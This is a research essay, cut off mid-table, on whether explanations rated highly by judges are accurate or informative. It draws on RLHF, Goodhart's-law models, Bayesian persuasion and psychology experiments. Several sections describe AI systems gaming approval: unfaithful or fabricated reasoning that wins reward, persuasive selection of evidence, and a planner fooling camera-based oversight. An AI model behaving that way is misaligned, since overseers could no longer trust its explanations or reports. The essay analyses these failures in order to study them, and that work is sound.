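# Do the explanations that satisfy a judge differ from those that are accurate or informative?

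## What it means for an explanation to satisfy, to be accurate and to inform

People who cannot check a decision for themselves often ask for an explanation instead. Patients ask doctors, borrowers ask banks, and users now ask AI systems. Developers usually train a system to explain its decisions by having people rate its explanations, then training it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. A high rating shows that somebody liked an explanation, but the explanation may still be false or leave people knowing no more than before.

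Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, compared two definitions of a good action in *Human arguments and AI control*. The post appeared on Arbital, a wiki for technical explanations, as part of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, whose index he last edited in February 2016. Under the first definition, an action is good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. Under the second, he would make that judgment after a long, idealized process of reflection. Nobody can carry out idealized reflection, so the first definition is the one an engineer might use. But AI systems would write the explanations, after training that rewards whatever people find compelling. The first definition therefore works only if a person can tell good actions from bad using explanations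 "chosen to be maximally compelling", without honesty or goodwill guiding the choice.

Christiano left open whether good explanations of this kind exist, or whether a system can reach some conclusions that it can never convincingly justify to anybody else. He thought the explanations would at least have to teach the unfamiliar concepts they rely on, and to cover the evidence against a conclusion as well as the evidence for it. He compared the situation to a consumer choosing financial products with help from finance professionals who do not care about him. The consumer has little time or knowledge, and controls only what earns the professionals a reward. Christiano also suggested trying this out with real experts and lay judges. In a companion post, *Advisor games*, he remarked that believing whichever adviser is more eloquent is a worthless rule unless right answers have more eloquent explanations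 for some fundamental reason.

### Who explains, who judges and who listens

The *explainer* is the person or AI system that produces the explanation. The *judge* is the person or model whose rating determines which explanations are selected or rewarded. The *listener* is the person or model that the explanation should inform. Christiano's consumer is both judge and listener. In AI training, the judge and listener are usually different people. Paid raters judge the explanations, and the listeners are users who come months later with questions the raters never saw.

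Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today. Its explanation could be that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold, or that he refuses it every third day and today is a third day. Assume the second explanation is true, because Bob does refuse ice cream every third day and the model learned this pattern and used it to make the prediction.

### Satisfaction

*Satisfaction* is how good an explanation seems to the judge, as measured by a rating or a choice. Most judges would presumably prefer the cold-day account, because they can look outside and confirm that it is cold, and they already know why cold weather might make somebody skip ice cream. The third-day account sounds like something the model made up.

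Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem* (XAI means explainable AI), describe the same mechanism in medical imaging. An AI system grades a brain tumour from a scan and displays a heatmap of the regions that mattered. The heatmap contains no reasoning, so the doctor supplies it: that region shows tumour enhancement, enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour, hence the grade. A good part of the satisfaction therefore comes from what the judge already believed. If the heatmap highlights healthy-looking tissue instead, the doctor has no background knowledge to fill the gap and finds the explanation unsatisfying, even if the system has found a real correlation that medicine does not yet know about. Bob's third-day habit is in the same position.

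Psychologists measure satisfaction in several ways, and *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) used three. In one study, 286 people predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how complex a satisfying explanation of some event would be. In another, 201 different people wrote a compelling explanation themselves. In a third, participants rated explanations that the researchers had written. These measures may not agree, because people are often poor at predicting their own preferences, as Lim and Oppenheimer acknowledge. Participants could also find an explanation satisfying without being able to find out whether it was right. For example, one scenario described the great year that "Friedman University" was having, but the university is invented, so its good year has no true explanation.

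Instead of asking participants whether an explanation satisfies them, AI researchers often compute a substitute measure called plausibility. Annotators mark the words or image regions that they think justify an answer, and software compares those marks with the ones the explanation highlights. One common score, intersection over union, divides the number of features marked by both the annotator and the system by the number marked by at least one of them. If a doctor marks ten regions and the system marks eight, with six in common, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it measures agreement with human reasons, so a correct but unfamiliar reason necessarily gets a low score.

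Satisfaction may still be a good guide to accuracy in general. Judges' existing beliefs are mostly true, at least about ice cream and weather. If Bob really had been refusing on cold days, the same preference would have led judges to the true explanation. Jin and colleagues note that when people explain things to one another, plausible explanations typically accompany correct decisions. They object only that nothing guarantees this link for a machine. Their position paper gives good reasons to think the link can break, but it includes no experiments and doesn't estimate how often it does.

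### Accuracy and informativeness

*Accuracy* is whether an explanation's claims about its subject are true. Measuring it requires access to the subject, for example through a record of Bob's refusals, an answer key or an expert everyone trusts. The window does not help, because both accounts of Bob fit today's refusal perfectly, so a judge who sees only today has no evidence that favours either.

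*Informativeness* is how much better the listener predicts, decides or solves new cases after hearing the explanation. Measuring this improvement requires a baseline, such as a listener who knows only that Bob usually takes ice cream and therefore guesses "accepts" every day. Over the next six days, with three more cold days and then three mild ones, this listener's guesses come out as follows.

| Day | Weather | What Bob does | Guess with no explanation | Guess from the cold-day account | Guess from the third-day account |
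|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| 2 | Cold | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| 3 | Cold | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| 4 | Mild | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 | Mild | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 6 | Mild | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Correct | | | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Compared with hearing no account, the listener makes two more correct guesses after hearing the third-day account and one fewer after hearing the cold-day account.

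That is only partly bad luck with the weather. Suppose a fraction *p* of days are cold and the weather has nothing to do with Bob's habit. A listener who trusts the cold-day account is right when Bob refuses on a cold day, which happens on *p*/3 of days, and when he accepts on a mild day, which happens on 2(1 − *p*)/3 of them, for a total of (2 − *p*)/3. Guessing "accepts" every day is right 2/3 of the time, so in the long run the cold-day account never does better than that guess, and it does worse the colder the climate. Over a single week, it can still do well by chance. If the only cold days were the third and the sixth, it would be right on six days out of six despite being false, which is a reason to distrust any test of informativeness that uses only a few new cases.

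An accurate explanation may not be informative either. Lim and Oppenheimer give the example that the San Francisco Forty-Niners lost the 2020 Super Bowl "because they scored fewer points", which they consider accurate but unsatisfying. It is also uninformative, since anybody who knows that a team lost already knows that it scored fewer points, and will predict the next game no better than before. In this case, a judge's dislike of the explanation correctly indicates that it is uninformative. Lim and Oppenheimer also expect a play-by-play account of the whole game to leave people unsatisfied, but a listener could learn quite a lot from it.

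Listeners can be tested on their decisions as well as their predictions. Suppose an AI system is right on 80 cases out of 100. A listener who accepts every answer scores 80. To do better, the listener has to reject some of the 20 wrong answers, and explanations help with that only if the ones for wrong answers are less convincing. Jin and colleagues argue that optimising explanations for plausibility removes this difference, so the person and the system together can do no better than the system alone. They would rather have developers aim for a high correlation between how plausible an explanation is and how good the decision behind it is, so that an unconvincing explanation of a wrong answer counts as a success.

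### Faithfulness

So far the explanation has been about Bob. An explanation can also be about the model, and its accuracy is then called *faithfulness*, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. If the model had based its answer on the weather, the cold-day explanation would faithfully report a mistaken belief about Bob.

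An explanation made up after the fact can predict an explainer's answers without describing how it reached them. Suppose Bob swims every third day and never eats ice cream before a swim, and a model predicts his refusals from the swimming sessions in his calendar. Asked why, the model replies that Bob refuses every third day. This is true of Bob, and it lets a listener predict the model's answers without error. The explanation therefore scores perfectly on *simulatability*, which is how well a listener who has read an explanation predicts the explainer's answers to new questions. It is still unfaithful, because the model used the calendar and never counted days. The listener's predictions fail only when a session moves, for example from Tuesday to Wednesday because the pool is closed.

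This suggests that an experimenter can measure faithfulness by changing only the supposed reason and seeing whether the answer changes. Moving the swimming session in the calendar shifts the model's prediction with it, while changing the day count has no effect. The test is harder to run on a large model, where the reason may be an internal state that nobody has located, and a judge who only reads explanations cannot run it at all.

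The stakes are higher in a case familiar from Christiano's later work. A model may predict that a smiling human face will appear on camera because it expects a person to stand there, or because it expects somebody to tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that a useful explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish the two. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people through cameras and other sensors. Some of the futures it could find look great on camera but are catastrophic. The judge has only the cameras to go on, just as the judge in Bob's case has only the window.

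### How ratings become training pressure

A rating by itself changes nothing about the explainer. It starts to matter when somebody uses it to select.

The simplest procedure is *best-of-n selection*. The system writes *n* candidate explanations, the judge rates them, and the user sees the one with the highest rating. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of being the cold-day account, and the judge prefers that account whenever it is available. With one candidate, users see it 5% of the time. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one is the cold-day account is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, and with 64 it is about 96%. Selection alone can therefore make a rare error the answer users usually see, without any change to the model. The mention of the weather is a *pleasing feature*, which here means a property that raises satisfaction without raising accuracy or informativeness.

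People cannot rate millions of candidates, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which outputs raters would prefer. They show raters pairs of outputs, record which one each rater prefers, and fit the model to those choices. The reward model gives each output a score *r*. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If raters choose the cold-day account over the third-day account 80% of the time, the scores that fit best differ by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The data record only which outputs the raters chose, not what Bob did on the sixth day.

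*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, changes the explainer itself. The system writes an output, the judge (usually a reward model) scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting from the original system and set its strength, β. In the idealized case where training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of one output against another by e raised to the power of their score gap divided by β. For Bob's two accounts, the raters' 80% preference for the cold-day account gives a multiplier of 4^(1/β). Starting from 5% of answers, the cold-day account rises to 17% when β is 1, to 46% when β is 0.5, and to 98% when β is 0.2.

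This arithmetic applies whether the account that raters prefer is true or false. If the raters had kept a diary of Bob's refusals and preferred the third-day account 80% of the time, the same training would have raised a true account from 5% to 98%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what judges like and what they can check, both of which people can measure.

Christiano considered a design of this general type early on. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, he described a system that mostly acts on its own but occasionally submits a proposed action to a human operator for a score, and learns to propose whatever would score highest. He listed three conditions for this to be safe. The system must be nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them. The operator, with help from AI assistants, must be able to evaluate those explanations as if she were as clever as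 the assistants. And the system must have no way to get approval by undermining the evaluation. He was unsure about the third condition, and warned that more sophisticated systems "may find unintended ways to cause the user to express approval".

Christiano considered rewarding the sum of the overseer's rating and a measure of how informative the explanation is. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, wrote that this causes trouble when a good explanation lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. In an invented example, a dubious action earns 9 points for approval and 2 for informativeness with a vague explanation, but 4 and 6 with a full one, so the vague explanation has the higher total, 11 to 10.

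## What theory predicts when explanations are selected for approval

In Saunders's example, an overseer compares two explanations of one action and rates the vague one a point higher. When a system writes a hundred explanations, the highest-rated one will usually be informative if some are much more informative than others and all are about equally pleasant to read, but it will mainly be pleasant if pleasantness is the main difference among them.

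A toy model puts numbers on this. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real explanations.

### A score with two parts

Suppose the judge gives each explanation a score *s* = *q* + *b*, where *q* is the explanation's informativeness and *b* is the effect of its pleasing features on the score. Assume that *q* and *b* are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system uses best-of-*n* selection with *n* = 100.

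A judge who could see *q* directly would pick an explanation with an expected *q* of 2.51, the average maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. But the judge sees only *s*, which has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 100 scores therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Since *q* and *b* contribute equally to the variation in scores, each makes up half of a high score on average, so the winner's expected *q* is about 1.77.

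So selection still helps a lot. A judge who responded only to *q* would need 16 candidates to reach a *q* of 1.77. This judge, who also responds to *b*, needs 100, but that matters little when candidates are very easy to write. However, anybody who reads the score of 3.55 as a measure of informativeness overestimates informativeness by a factor of two. Averaging the scores of many judges would shrink *b* only where their tastes differ.

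Tight selection also weakens the correlation between score *s* and quality *q* among the selected explanations. It is 0.71 over the whole pool, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that for normal distributions this correlation always falls to zero as selection tightens, even if *q* and *b* are correlated. They also prove that expected quality keeps rising, provided quality varies more than the error does, and they call this combination benign. Therefore, finding that ratings barely track informativeness among explanations that have already been selected does not show that the selection did any damage.

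### When selection makes explanations worse

Assuming that *q* and *b* are independent was optimistic, because an explanation has limited room and a reassuring sentence takes the place of an informative one. Caveats inform people but also annoy them. Suppose instead that *q* and *b* have a correlation of −0.6, and that candidates differ more in appeal than in substance, with a standard deviation of 2 for *b* and still 1 for *q*.

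The variance of the score is now 1 + 4 − 2 × 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 2.6, which gives a standard deviation of 1.61. The covariance between *q* and *s* is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a higher score now predicts a less informative explanation. The expected *q* of the best-scoring candidate out of 100 is 2.51 × (−0.2)/1.61, or about −0.31. The user would do better on average with a candidate drawn at random, and writing more candidates lowers the expected *q* further.

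| Candidates | Expected *q* if the judge could see *q* | Expected *q*, independent case | Expected *q*, correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −0.40 |

In general, selection does harm in this model when the correlation is below −(standard deviation of *q*)/(standard deviation of *b*). With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the threshold is −0.5. The result is sensitive near that threshold, and at a correlation of −0.4 the winner's expected *q* is +0.27. Selection can't do harm if *b* varies no more than *q* does, because a correlation can't be below −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi's guarantee of rising quality assumes that *b* varies no more than *q*, so it doesn't cover the harmful example.

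The trade-off and the spread both depend on the explainer as well as the judge. A weak system writes explanations that range from nonsense to correct, so *q* varies widely and approval is a decent guide to it. Once every candidate is competent, *q* varies less, but charm may vary as much as before. The same judge could then go from being helpful to being harmful without any change in taste, so examining the judge alone would not reveal the problem.

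### Very high scores

Normal distributions have thin tails, meaning that values far from the average are extremely rare. In the independent case, a candidate that scores 10 needs a *b* of 7 if its *q* is 3, and a *b* of 10 if its *q* is 0. A *b* of 7 is more than a hundred billion times as likely as a *b* of 10, so such a score is strong evidence that the explanation is informative.

That evidence disappears when *b* is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that *b* exceeds *x* shrinks only as *x*^−2.5. Then *b* is 2.4 times as likely to exceed 7 as to exceed 10, but only 1.08 times as likely to exceed 97 as to exceed 100. A candidate that scores 100 almost certainly has an enormous *b*, and its *q* could be anything. In practice, a heavy tail would mean that a few rare tricks, perhaps a turn of phrase or a kind of flattery, raise a judge's score by a huge amount.

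Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model selection as keeping only candidates that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as raising *n*. If quality and error are independent, the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, then as the threshold rises, the expected quality of the survivors falls back to the average of the unselected pool. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is thin-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

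*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes a case where quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error in the score follows a power law with a standard deviation only 1/256 that of quality. Score and quality are almost perfectly correlated over the whole pool. Yet as selection tightens, expected quality first rises, then falls sharply to what it would have been with no selection. For errors of this kind, the paper suggests a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, it is unwise to keep fewer than about the top half of candidates. Safely keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

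They also find that if quality has a heavier tail than the error, approval becomes a more reliable measure of quality the harder one selects for it. This may well be true of some explanations. Occasionally one contains the single idea that makes a difficult subject clear, and even a judge with erratic tastes will pick it out.

RLHF penalizes a system for drifting from the original, but Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot reliably prevent the bad cases when the reward is heavy-tailed. With the tail above, an output originally has a 10^−15 probability of having a *b* above a million. If the system changes so that one output in 100,000 does, the average score rises by at least 10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of drift, is only about 0.0002, whereas raising the average of a standard normal score by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50. The other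 99,999 outputs are unchanged, so users get no benefit from the higher score.

People who rate on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because the scale is bounded. Reward models have no such limit, so Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one, and then searched for strings that the larger one would score highly. The scores of the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, and the search found no score above 2.24, against an average of 0.33. These results are mildly reassuring, although any search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

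Independence is the weaker assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They suspect that this explains earlier experiments in which quality declined as training against a reward model continued. One of their examples involves a judge who recognises very good and very bad explanations exactly and makes mistakes only about the middling ones, where quality lies between −1 and 1. The mistakes are thin-tailed and average out to zero. Yet any explanation with a very high score is now almost certainly a middling one that got lucky, so tighter selection stops helping. (Kwa and colleagues put the limiting quality at 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because the middling explanations closest to 1 need the least luck. It stops rising either way.)

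El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selection lowers quality without limit. The judge's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, so an ordinary check for bias would not detect a problem. Only the tails differ, with worse candidates having heavier-tailed errors. Nobody has established that explanations fit this pattern, but they plausibly could, because the facts limit how exciting a true account can be, while an invented one can be as dull or exciting as its author likes.

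El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shifts a user's declared tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, estimated and actual user satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The algorithm with the highest estimate delivered an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best available delivered 56,539. They do not offer this simple simulation as compelling evidence about deployed systems, but it shows that the candidate with the highest estimate can be far worse than the best one even when estimated and actual satisfaction correlate strongly across all candidates.

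A judge may fail to tell two explanations apart even without rare tricks or unusual tails. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed rewards, describes a reward as a lossy compression of what people want. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore get the same score. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training may favor it over the proof.

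### A gap without any bias

All of these failures arise because the judge has tastes or blind spots. But an explainer can win approval without informing anyone even if the judge is perfectly rational and every statement is true.

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The court's judge wants correct verdicts and considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

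Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, and it clears the other 40. When it points to guilt, the defendant is guilty with probability one half, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.

| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
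|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fully revealing | 30 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Without evidence, the judge acquits all 100 defendants and decides 70 cases correctly. With the prosecutor's evidence, she convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and acquits the other 40, who are innocent, so she again decides 70 cases correctly. If conviction stands for approval, approval has risen from 0% to 60% without making her decisions more accurate. She is indifferent between convicting and acquitting the 60 people the investigation pointed to, but the result barely depends on this tie. If the investigation pointed to 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to convict and would decide 71 cases correctly.

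She does learn something, because she is now certain that 40 defendants are innocent. If she estimated the probability of guilt in each case, her mean squared error would be 0.15 with the evidence and 0.21 without it. So whether this explanation counts as informative depends on whether we test her probability estimates or her verdicts.

The prosecutor gets the verdict he wants by choosing what to investigate. An AI system that never lies has the same freedom to choose which features of a decision to analyse or which examples to show.

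The judge's rationality does limit the damage. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor a larger gain, so 60% is the highest conviction rate she can get. A stricter judge lowers that limit. If the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and about 97 of the judge's verdicts will be correct. The judge still gains nothing by her own standards, because a 90% threshold means she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. But her strictness makes the same prosecutor provide much better evidence, as measured by the number of correct verdicts.

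The form of the reward matters too. Suppose the judge reports her probability of guilt instead of a verdict, and the prosecutor's pay is proportional to it. A rational judge's probabilities must average 30% whatever investigation he chooses, so every investigation earns him the same on average and he has no reason to choose an informative one. If he is instead paid the square of her probability, he does best by revealing everything, which earns 0.30 on average, compared with 0.09 for no investigation. A thumbs-up is closer to the verdict, because it also gives the explainer a sharp threshold to aim at.

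The model requires the explainer to know a lot about the judge. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) does not know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not, that figure is consistent with any rate of guilt between 20% and 70%. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies the model to persuasive AI and includes the objection that listing all the possible states of the world will usually be impossible. This is a fair objection to using the model to calculate an optimal strategy, but it is less reassuring about training, where a system can find a winning strategy by trial and error without anyone writing the list.

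### How differing interests limit talk

The prosecutor had to report his results honestly, but most AI explanations are free text, which takes no effort to write and doesn't have to be true. Economists call this cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much of it a rational listener can believe.

Suppose an explainer knows how strong the evidence for its answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The user wants to trust the answer exactly as much as the evidence warrants, but the explainer wants the user's trust to be 0.1 higher. The user cannot rely on precise reports, because if the user believed them, an explainer with evidence of strength 0.5 would report 0.6. The user would learn to discount the reports, the explainer would inflate them further, and the numbers would lose their meaning.

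Vague reports can survive in equilibrium, where Crawford and Sobel prove that the explainer reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that in this case each interval must be 0.4 longer than the one below it, which is four times the difference in interests. Only two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The user responds to "weak" with a trust of 0.15 and to "strong" with 0.65. An explainer at the boundary would like a trust of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired mistakes in the original proof without changing the theorem.

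If the difference in interests shrinks to 0.02, the explainer can credibly distinguish five intervals, and the user learns much more. If it grows to 0.25 or beyond, the user learns nothing from the explainer. The user in this model never trusts too much on average, because she allows for the explainer's bias. But she loses detail, and the explainer would also be better off if she could believe it. Closer interests therefore make talk more informative in this model. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when the explainer chooses the investigation, closer interests can instead reduce what the user learns.

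An explainer trained only to win approval is a more extreme case, because approval earns it the same reward whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that if a sender always wants the listener to say yes, every equilibrium is uninformative. A rational rater would therefore ignore the explanation, but real raters presumably do not, in which case their approval depends on whatever sways them.

An explainer that wants approval can still give credible information when it has no stake in *which* answer the user accepts. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller knows what each is worth to the buyer, anything from 0 to 1, and wants a sale. Praising both products is useless, but the seller can credibly say which one is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer.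 By the same logic, a system rewarded for approval might rank two answers honestly but give no useful information about whether either is good. The seller is honest only because it earns the same from either product. If one product earned slightly more, or one answer were slightly more popular with judges, the seller or the system would have a reason to distort the comparison.

### Is checking easier than producing?

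A serious counterargument is that approval will track the truth because judges can check explanations, which is usually much easier than producing them. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. A true explanation should also be easier to defend, because it will fit every new fact a judge finds, while a false one needs a new invention each time. For example, a judge can refute the theory that cold weather puts Bob off ice cream by asking what he did on the last four cold days.

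If that is right, questioning makes false explanations much less appealing, *b* becomes positively correlated with *q*, and stronger selection would be desirable. In the first version of the toy model, a correlation of +0.5 raises the expected *q* of the best of 100 explanations from 1.77 to 2.17.

Economics has an even more optimistic version. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with a line of work, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose explainers can prove how good their evidence is, on a scale from 1 to 10. An explainer with a 10 will prove it. The judge then knows that anyone who stays silent has at most a 9, so an explainer with a 9 will prove it too, to avoid being mistaken for someone with weaker evidence, and so on down the scale. By assuming that anyone who stays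 silent has the weakest evidence, the judge learns how good everyone's evidence is.

This works only if the explainer already has the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow also analyse a prosecutor who may conceal his results but can report only what he can prove, and he still wins convictions in 60% of cases. Because the judge is suspicious, the prosecutor has to reveal everything he knows, but he has chosen an investigation from which he learns very little. The judge can do better only if somebody other than the explainer chooses at least some of the questions, as in the example where the judge asks about Bob's last four cold days.

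That judge also needs a diary of Bob's refusals, because looking out of the window would only make the false account more satisfying. Defending the truth has the same problem, because an explainer can fit a false account to the judge's beliefs but must fit a true one to the facts. Questioning favours the truth when it brings in new facts, but it may well favour the falsehood when the judge can rely only on her own sense of what is likely.

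The argument from easy checking is much stronger for answers than for the faithfulness of explanations, because a check can confirm an answer without testing the explanation. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the answer but doesn't show how the system found it. Wang and colleagues make this point about training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. A system that guesses the right answer and attaches made-up reasoning gets the same reward as one that worked it out.

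Raters may also lack the time to check every step of an argument, even if checking it is far easier than inventing it. If a twenty-step argument contains one false step, a rater who checks five steps at random will catch it only a quarter of the time.

A good check that occasionally misses will also fail if the search is unlimited. Suppose that, as before, each candidate has a 5% chance of being an appealing false account that the judge will prefer if she doesn't see through it, and that she now has a 90% chance of seeing through each one. Each candidate then has a 0.5% chance of fooling her. With 64 candidates, the chance that at least one fools her is about 27%, down from 96% without the check, but with 1,000 candidates it is over 99%. To keep the risk constant, her miss rate has to fall about as fast as the number of candidates rises. A person reading prose can't get her miss rate to practically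 zero, as a computer proof checker can.

A second explainer who looks for the weak step could save the judge much of this work. Wolitzky describes a simple arrangement in which two well-informed senders both report the truth because the listener will take an action they both hate if their reports differ. He adds that such an action may not exist in realistic cases. The threat also only deters a sender from lying alone. Two copies of one system, trained on the same ratings, could give the judge the same pleasing falsehood without triggering the punishment.

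## Experiments on which explanations people find satisfying and whether they learn from them

The toy model split a judge's score into informativeness and the effect of pleasing features. Psychologists can measure that effect by adding something useless to an explanation and seeing whether people rate it higher. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues did this with facts about the brain in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), and dozens of experiments have followed. Far fewer have also tested what people learned from the explanations they liked.

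### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues used short descriptions of 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge". When people estimate how many others know a fact, they guess too high if they know it themselves. For example, about half the public knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, but somebody who knows it might say that 80% of people do.

Participants then read an explanation of the finding and rated how satisfying it was, from −3 to +3. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. Each explanation also came in a version that mentioned brain scans and attributed the finding to frontal lobe circuitry "known to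 be involved in self-knowledge". Both explanations got the same added words, which expert neuroscientists agreed explained nothing.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding brain information made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. It made good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

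The effect has held up fairly well. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,800 participants. According to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, this meta-analysis found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. With so many participants, even a mild effect can easily be highly significant, meaning that chance is very unlikely to have produced it.

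Väth and colleagues also repeated the experiment online, in German and English. They had planned on 1,000 people but got 1,624 ratings from 430 people. At every level of expertise, people rated good explanations higher than bad ones, and in the fitted model a good explanation doubled the odds of a higher rating. But the average ratings were surprisingly close, at 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for bad ones. Ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations.

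The brain sentence helped mainly with people who knew less. The model's coefficients imply the following effects.

| Expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating with the brain sentence, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
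| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

The model is based on the assumption that each step up the scale changes the effect by the same factor, so the trend is more reliable than any single row. The scale also combines general education with knowledge of the brain, so we cannot tell from the study which of the two protects people.

Väth and colleagues had a second set of data that looked different. Since 2008, biology and biochemistry undergraduates at the University of Göttingen had been rating the curse-of-knowledge explanations during a lecture on good scientific practice. Each of 887 students rated one version, on a scale from −2 to +2. They liked the good explanation best without the brain sentence and second best with it, and they gave both bad explanations much lower ratings. (The paper prints two conflicting sets of classroom averages, but both have this pattern.)

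The difference probably has more to do with this particular finding than with science students seeing through the trick. The class rated only one of the 18 findings, and online participants with roughly the same education ranked that finding's explanations in the same order. The pattern also became clear only after about 400 ratings, and individual year groups of 50 or 60 students varied a lot, so small studies of satisfaction may be unreliable.

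McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that pictures of brains make scientific reasoning look better. Several later studies did not find this effect, and Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, concluded that there was little evidence that brain images unduly influence people. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people rated neuroscience studies more highly only when the conclusions confirmed what they already believed. This would fit the earlier observation that satisfaction comes partly from a judge's existing beliefs. However, their experiment had no comparison version without neuroscience, so it cannot show whether the neuroscience affected the ratings.

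### Length and jargon

Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, and people might just like long explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of length and neuroscience. They added empty psychological wording to the explanations without neuroscience, and trimmed the ones with neuroscience to match the length of the short originals. Undergraduates and online workers rated the results on the same scale from −3 to +3.

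| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference | Chance that a random rating from the first group is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation or restatement | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 | 61% |
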